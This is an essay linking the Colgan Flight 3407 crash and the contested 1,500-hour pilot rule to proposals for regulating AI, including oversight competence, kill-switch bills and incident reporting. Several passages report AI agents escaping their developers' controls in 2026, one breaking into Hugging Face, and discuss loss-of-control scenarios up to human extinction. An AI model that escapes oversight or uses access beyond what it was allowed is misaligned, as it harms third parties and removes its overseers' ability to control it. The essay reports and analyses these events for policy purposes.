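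Because there were too few crashes to study, Melanie Todd and Matthew Thomas of the University of South Australia studied ordinary flights. According to *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012), trained observers sat in the cockpit on 287 short jet flights at one Australian airline. They checked whether the pilot met six criteria for a stable approach, such as the right speed and flight path, and rated each crew on skills such as communication and decision making. About 17 percent of the first officers had 1,500 hours or fewer.

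The low-hour first officers flew as accurately as the others but left the autopilot on longer, disconnecting it at an average of 655 feet on approach, compared with 1,168 feet for the high-hour group. Crews that paired an experienced captain with a low-hour first officer also scored lower on monitoring and cross-checking. Todd and Thomas thought this might be chance and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. The result still deserves a follow-up, because poor monitoring was one of the failures on Flight 3407. The study's main limit is that nothing went badly wrong on these flights, so it provides little evidence about how a low-hour pilot copes with a stall warning at night. The researchers suggested testing this in simulators.

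Shane (2015), in *The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling*, compared new first officers at one regional airline before and after the rule.

| | Hired 2005 to 2008 | Hired August 2013 to November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 232 | 184 |
| Average flight hours | 1,654 | 3,095 |
| Needed extra training | 9% | 33% |
| Completed training | 96% | 90% |

The later group had almost twice the experience and did worse, but this does not show that flying more makes people worse pilots. Among recruits who already had 1,500 hours or more, the share needing extra training rose from 8 percent in the earlier group to 35 percent in the later one, so something other than hours must have changed. The airline may have been choosing from weaker applicants, or its course may have become harder. Shane did not control for the pilots' education or background. The FAA had predicted in 2013 that airlines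 with poor pay might see more failures once the pool of eligible pilots shrank, and these results fit that prediction.

The Pilot Source Study, a much larger project, had similar results. According to the trade publication The Air Current, its 2018 edition covered nearly 10,000 pilots, and those with 1,500 hours or fewer tended to do better in initial training. These studies make it hard to argue that requiring 1,500 hours gives airlines better trainees, although good results in training don't necessarily mean safe flying years later.

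### What the hours consist of

Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours on the night of the crash, as critics of the rule point out. But the rule applies when an airline first puts a pilot in the cockpit, and neither had 1,500 hours when Colgan hired them. The first officer was only 30 hours short, a few weeks' flying. The captain was almost 900 short. At the FAA's figure of 500 hours a year, he would have needed another 21 months, and he might have given up or found a different job.

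It is less clear that those extra hours would have made him a better captain. He flew more than 2,700 hours after joining Colgan and still pulled back when the stick shaker went off. The Air Current reports that the FAA thought its new requirements together would have made the crash about 35 percent less likely.

The Air Current also offers a plausible explanation for why this crash led to a rule about inexperienced pilots. The victims' families could read the pilots' conversation about icing in the published transcript. The first officer, who had seen little icing, said she had 1,600 hours before joining Colgan, and the captain replied that he had been hired with about 625. The exchange reads like a confession of inexperience, but it also shows that a pilot could log almost 1,500 hours and hardly ever encounter icing.

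The rule does little to prevent that. According to Perkinson, the 1,500 hours must include 500 of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. Pilots can fill much of the rest however they like, and many do it by teaching beginners in small airplanes. Congress had told the FAA to make sure pilots had enough hours in difficult conditions, but the agency met that requirement with its new classroom and simulator course.

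Defenders of the rule have a better argument, which is that pilots learn judgement from hours spent in command. Someone flying alone has to decide whether to turn back, with no captain to ask. Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, says passengers should not have to put up with "on-the-job training in an airliner". The evidence against the rule mostly doesn't address this argument, because no study described here tests judgement in an emergency, but the defenders have no data of their own.

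### Supply, pay and pressure

Boss and colleagues estimate that the new law barred airlines from hiring more than 100,000 commercial pilots, about 45 percent of the potential supply, until those pilots had more hours. Regional airlines say this caused a shortage, but ALPA denies it. In 2022 the union said that the United States had produced nearly 52,000 pilots with full or restricted ATP certificates since mid-2013, while the industry had hired 30,000. Those totals don't show how many of the pilots wanted a regional job at the pay on offer. CAPA, the other pilots' group that had pushed for the rule, had told the FAA that there would be a shortage only of pilots willing to work for low wages.

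Pay did eventually rise. The Air Current says regional first officers started at around $21 per flight hour in 2009, or $30 adjusted for inflation. In June 2022, two of American Airlines' regional subsidiaries announced a starting rate of $90.

This is the basis for The Air Current's most interesting point in the rule's favour, which is that making pilots scarce gives them more power to refuse unsafe work. When airlines can easily replace their pilots, the pilots may be afraid to raise safety concerns, and on low wages they may be unable to afford a sick day or a proper bed. The first officer of Flight 3407, for example, was ill, and one reason she gave for flying was that the company would pay for her hotel at the other end. Another Colgan pilot told the television programme *Frontline* that when he reported fatigue after several 16-hour days, managers suggested he falsify his records and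 fly one more leg.

The FAA's method could not have detected this kind of benefit, because the agency looked at the qualifications of pilots who had crashed. But nobody has measured the benefit, and the big raises came 13 years after the crashes stopped. The Air Current also notes that money spent on pilots isn't available for maintenance or better aircraft, and that new pilots, often in debt, now spend longer in charter and commuter work, where they may face the same pressures with less public attention.

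### Attempts to change the rule

Few other countries have a 1,500-hour minimum for first officers, according to FLYING's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training*. Many train beginners specifically for airline work, and some issue a multicrew pilot licence, which lets its holder fly only as part of an airline crew. The FAA asked in 2012 whether it should offer this licence. Just over half of the 79 people and organisations that replied were in favour, but the agency decided there was too little data on how these pilots performed. Other regulators' acceptance of a shorter route does not show that it is equally safe.

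The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, wants the United States to move towards competency-based training, in which pilots advance by showing that they can perform specific tasks to a set standard, however many hours that takes. The foundation also called for tougher screening, more use of simulators, better instructors, and training in communication and decision making, skills pilots usually pick up on the job. ALPA responded with the argument from dates again, saying the foundation had left out the safety record since 2010.

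Republic Airways, a regional carrier, made a version of this argument in 2022, when it asked the FAA to let it hire graduates of its own academy at 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. It said its training was just as structured as the military's and would cost $75,000, compared with about $171,000 for flight training and a degree at a public university. Babbitt, a former head of both the FAA and ALPA, supported the request. He said structured training was more valuable than flying a single-engine airplane for hundreds of hours with no curriculum or mentor.

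The FAA refused that September. *The pilot shortage isn't so bad that a regional airline can hire* (Koenig, 2022) reported the agency's reasons: Republic's training was not comparable to the military's, and an exemption "would adversely affect safety". The second reason is hard to reconcile with the FAA's failure in 2013 to find any safety benefit from the 1,500 hours. Republic's chief executive, Bryan Bedford, insisted that the plan would have made flying safer.

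SkyWest, another regional airline, found a way around the rule. In 2025 it got approval for a subsidiary to fly scheduled passengers in 30-seat jets under the FAA's charter and commuter regulations, which don't include the first officer requirement.

Bedford now runs the FAA. In December 2025 he told a Senate committee that he supported the 1,500-hour rule, combined with structured training, and that he always had, "contrary to what some of the press might say". The rule was still in force when Perkinson wrote in February 2026. The debate continued in September, when the trade publication AIN ran a column headed *Does Pilot Flight Time Equate to Competency?* (2026).

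## What the case is used to argue about AI

Few writers on AI name Flight 3407, and most of those who do wrote before today's AI systems existed. *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Lowy, 2011), an Associated Press report, put a photograph of the burning wreck above officials' worries that pilots were losing their hands-on instincts. The technology writer Nicholas Carr made the fullest use of the case. His *All Can Be Lost* (2013) opened with the crash and went on to doctors, accountants and everyone else who works through software. He later extended the argument to cars in *Tesla and the glass cockpit problem*, a post on the blog Rough Type. Maria Konnikova's 2014 essay in The New Yorker used the crash to introduce research on whether reliable automation lets pilots' attention drift.

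No prominent text about current AI appears to mention the crash, the 2010 Act or the 1,500-hour rule. The case can still serve as a precedent for duties on AI providers, or as a warning about them, but anyone using it this way has to build most of the argument from the record.

Arguments about AI refer to aviation in general far more often than to Flight 3407. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, asks whether airlines' safety lessons carry over to AI, and researchers at MIT have proposed aviation regulation as a model for AI in health care. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) uses the example of pilots to warn about lost skills and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

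*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the Colgan case by citing the FAA's guidance on recovering from upsets, a part of pilot training that changed after the crash. But it cites the guidance for aviation's definition of "loss of control", which is an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. Stix and colleagues found other industries' definitions of limited use for AI, partly because an AI system could itself be causing the loss of control.

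### Losing the skill to take over

Carr's argument rests on a 1983 article by the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for trouble. People are bad at watching, and research going back to wartime radar operators suggests that attention to a steady display fades within about half an hour. Skills also decay without use. The machine then hands back control in a difficult situation, to someone who is out of practice and may not know what has been happening.

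Some of this has good support in aviation. Matthew Ebbatson, a researcher at Cranfield University, had 66 airline pilots land a Boeing 737 by hand in a simulator, in bad weather and with a failed engine. According to Rough Type, those who had flown more by hand in the previous two months did better, and airspeed control was especially prone to decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a later study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flight experience did. Both results are correlations, but they count against using lifetime hours as the measure of readiness.

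Colgan is a poor fit for the argument that automation erodes pilots' skills. Carr wrote that the pilots didn't have much to do. That may be true of the cruise, but the first officer was busy in the last minute and the captain was setting the engine power himself, so the automation was not controlling speed. The crew who made a similar mistake at Burlington a month later were flying by hand. The Colgan captain had never practised a sudden autopilot disconnect with a stall warning already going, so he can't have lost that skill through disuse.

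*Automation Nation* (2014), Mark Bauerlein's Washington Examiner review of Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, gives both the NTSB's explanation and Carr's. The NTSB blamed poor monitoring and a wrong response to the warning. Carr thought the crew monitored poorly because they relied too much on the autopilot. Konnikova likewise thought that three of the four contributing factors suggested a simple failure to pay attention. Inattention may explain how the airplane got slow, but it doesn't explain why the captain pulled back on the control column.

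One finding supports Carr. Simulator tests that Gan and Gan cite suggest that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that hand flying requires. The Colgan crew failed at tasks that depend on those thinking skills, such as keeping track of speed and working out what a warning meant. But nobody measured how well they did these tasks before they flew automated airplanes, and the captain's training records show trouble with airspeed from early on.

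Air France Flight 447, which crashed less than four months later, is a better example and appears in some of the literature on AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) uses it to show how people can fail to understand an automated system even when they still have manual control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice on its speed sensors produced false readings and the autopilot disengaged. The pilot at the controls kept pulling back through a stall warning. The airplane fell 35,000 feet in about three minutes, and all 228 people aboard died. The automation on Flight 447 disengaged because of bad data and left the crew with a problem they had not created, while the automation on Flight 3407 worked as designed throughout.

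Skill may not be enough if the handover leaves too little time. Rough Type mentions experiments at Virginia Tech in which drivers of self-driving cars took an average of 17 seconds to respond to a request to take over. On Flight 3407, only seven seconds passed between the first stall warning and the activation of the stick pusher. Some technologists conclude that the human operator should be removed. Kevin Kelly, for example, thinks humans should not be flying planes in the long run. Carr replies that every machine eventually fails or meets something its designers did not foresee. That is true, but it doesn't show that a person would do better when that happens.

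### Skill loss with AI

The closest measured case from AI is in medicine. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Gan and Gan summarise, several centres introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. The doctors may have lost skill, but because the study was observational, they may also have made less effort or seen different patients.

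Gan and Gan offer a model of why an organisation might knowingly let skills decline. A skilled person and an automated checker catch some of the same errors. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their worked example, while the checkers work, the organisation with the best one detects 99.3 percent of errors and the organisation with the weakest detects 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker, which has stopped routine practice, detects 21.5 percent, and the other detects 75 percent.

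Retraining after a failure comes too late to help at first. If people lose 10 percent of their capability in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organisation has to start with about 37 percent more capability than it needs, because three losses of 10 percent will bring it down to the required level. These figures are illustrative, and real rates of decay could be much lower or higher.

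### What a competence duty would test

The EU AI Act of 2024 already requires competent human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage without AI. A company might try to comply just by running a training course and recording who attended.

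Older industries have more definite rules, which mix two approaches:

| Rule | Practice it counts | Performance it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500-hour rule | Lifetime flight hours | Written and flight tests for the certificate |
| FAA rule on recent flying | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | None in this rule |
| US reactor operator's licence | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Annual operating test |
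| EU AI Act, Article 26 | None specified | None specified |

The reactor rule is the most useful model. It requires recent practice as well as a test, and an operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Counting hours or shifts alone can miss the skill that matters. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly more by hand, but three years later the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency was not in a good position to tell how often they did.

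For AI, Gan and Gan propose testing how many errors people detect with and without the automated checker. An employer could plant known errors in the work a reviewer checks, withdraw the AI and see how many the reviewer finds. The NTSB's advice on stall training suggests doing this without notice, because pilots who expected the exercise had learned to perform the exercise. But such a test covers only errors someone has thought to plant. Keeping up the skill also costs money. In Gan and Gan's example, guaranteeing that people catch at least half the errors during any failure adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the best checker.

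### Disasters and binding duties

The argument for using a disaster to pass safety laws is that evidence alone often isn't enough to get them passed. The Colgan crash supports this, because the FAA finalized its long-delayed pilot rest rules only after the crash led Congress to set a deadline.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls. In one case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, LawAI co-hosted an event on the failures.

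On 23 July, members of the House unveiled a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) tied the bill directly to the OpenAI incident. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, published by ARI (2026), cited the summer's incidents as grounds for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

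Critics of quick legislation worry about what lawmakers will choose to regulate. Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that hurried lawmakers get the details wrong and that their mistakes last, because businesses and regulators organise themselves around a statute once it exists. Their main AI example is the compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and ordinary models soon pass the threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) makes a similar argument from history, comparing California's vetoed AI safety bill, S.B. 1047, with earlier regulations that failed to prevent harm or caused new problems.

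The 1,500-hour rule could be a good example for Dickinson and Frazier. Flight hours are easy to count but only loosely related to what went wrong near Buffalo. The rule is also still in force, although the FAA could not identify any reduction in accidents from the certificate requirement.

But haste explains only part of this. The House first voted for the hours requirement before the NTSB had reported, but Congress had had the board's findings for six months when it passed the final law, and it kept the requirement. The number was familiar from captains' licences and had organised supporters, and waiting longer would not obviously have changed that. The same Act also called for better stall training and a database of pilots' records, which did address the investigators' findings, and delay hurt those reforms.

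Dickinson and Frazier suggest three safeguards for legislatures that insist on acting. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless lawmakers renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until the regulator can enforce it. A retrospective review checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply existing ideas such as negligence and defective design to new facts. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, so relying on them offers less protection where the first harm could be very large.

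### The Washington collision

The next major US airline crash after Colgan shows that a disaster doesn't guarantee a new law. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a military helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft, according to California Insider's *After Deadly Crashes, Long-Overdue Aviation Updates Accelerate*.

This time, campaigners were calling for a remedy that investigators had already proposed. Tim Lilley, whose son died in the collision, wrote in FLYING that following a 2008 NTSB recommendation could have prevented it. The board had recommended that aircraft in congested airspace carry equipment to broadcast their position and receive the positions of others. Lilley urged Congress to pass the ROTOR Act.

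Almost 22 months after the Washington crash, Congress had still not passed the ROTOR Act, whereas the Colgan law took less than 18 months. *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly* (2026), published by the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA on 23 November, describes the union lobbying alongside victims' families for the ROTOR Act and a related bill, the ALERT Act. Bereaved families campaigned for change after both crashes, so grief and publicity can't account for the difference. The Colgan measures had the advantage of being attached to a tax bill that Congress urgently needed to pass. Some changes did follow the Washington crash without the new law, including airspace restrictions and more investment in air traffic control.

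### The AI bills before Congress

AI legislation has also moved slowly since the first announcements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

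| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Safety standards set by government, and liability for developers |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, and it can be judged by the questions Congress might have asked of the hours rule. The first is whether it addresses an identified cause, which it does in part. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, whereas the MONITOR Act's approval comes before release. The earlier timing matters because agents can cause harm while a company is still testing them. But requiring more testing doesn't make the tests secure, and several of the summer's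 incidents happened during tests. The bill's liability rule addresses the cause better, since it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face.

The cost of the SAFE AI Act is unclear, and Hashim and colleagues report no estimate. The FAA estimated the cost of the airline certificate requirement at $6.4 billion, but only after Congress had made it law. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, so an estimate could influence what it requires.

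The draft bill's limits look easier to revise than the hours rule because a regulator could change them without a new statute. The bill would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Most of it would take effect after 18 months, which gives the government time to hire evaluators. This delay resembles a sunrise clause, except that the date would not depend on whether the evaluators were ready. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

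Incident reporting is a more modest idea with a clearer parallel in aviation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that varied by developer size. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Lawmakers can require such reports without knowing the right remedy in advance, but the reports are of little use unless someone has the skill and access to investigate the incidents.

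### Where the comparison breaks down

The 1,500-hour rule bound pilots and airlines, while most of the proposed AI duties would bind the company that builds the system. The nearest equivalents to those duties in the Colgan case are the NTSB's findings about the cockpit's speed warnings. Congress left those findings out of the 2010 Act, so the Act is weak support for imposing duties on AI companies. Carr's remedies were about design too. He suggested software that returns control to people at irregular intervals, so that they stay alert and in practice.

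The distinction is less clear when AI companies run their own agents. In the OpenAI incident, OpenAI both built and operated the agents, as if the Q400's manufacturer had also been the airline. The AI provider would then have duties covering both design and operation.

Congress could also extend an existing licence requirement to first officers. People who supervise AI have no common licence. A radiologist and a software reviewer need different skills, so a general certificate for AI supervisors would probably test very little. Professions that already license their members, such as medicine, could instead add a test of unaided work where AI has become routine.

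A more serious gap is that AI has no equivalent to the NTSB. Because the board was separate from the FAA, it could criticise the FAA's oversight of Colgan. According to ARI's letter, companies have not fully disclosed incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Government evaluators inside the companies would help, but a regulator that had approved a model would be in an awkward position when investigating its failure. Congress could create a separate investigator, though lawmakers may also add a remedy the investigator never requested, as they did after the Colgan crash.

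AI also changes faster than aviation. Airlines could spend five years preparing new stall training because stalls would still work the same way afterward. An AI rule that names a particular technique or threshold could be out of date before it takes effect. Putting the aim in the statute and the technical details in regulations would reduce this problem, if the regulator can update them quickly enough.

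The last difference is the size of the possible disaster. Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. Airlines became safe partly by learning from those accidents, and no single crash threatened the society that had to learn from it. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control over AI into three degrees: events that are fairly easy to contain, events that cause great damage but that people can still contain, and human extinction, which would leave nobody to pass new laws.

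One reply is that regulators can learn from smaller failures first, as they could from the approach to Burlington, where nobody was hurt. That incident was informative because the airplane had the same switch and stall warning as the one that crashed near Buffalo. But a small AI failure may have different causes from a large one, and the company may replace the model before investigators finish studying it.
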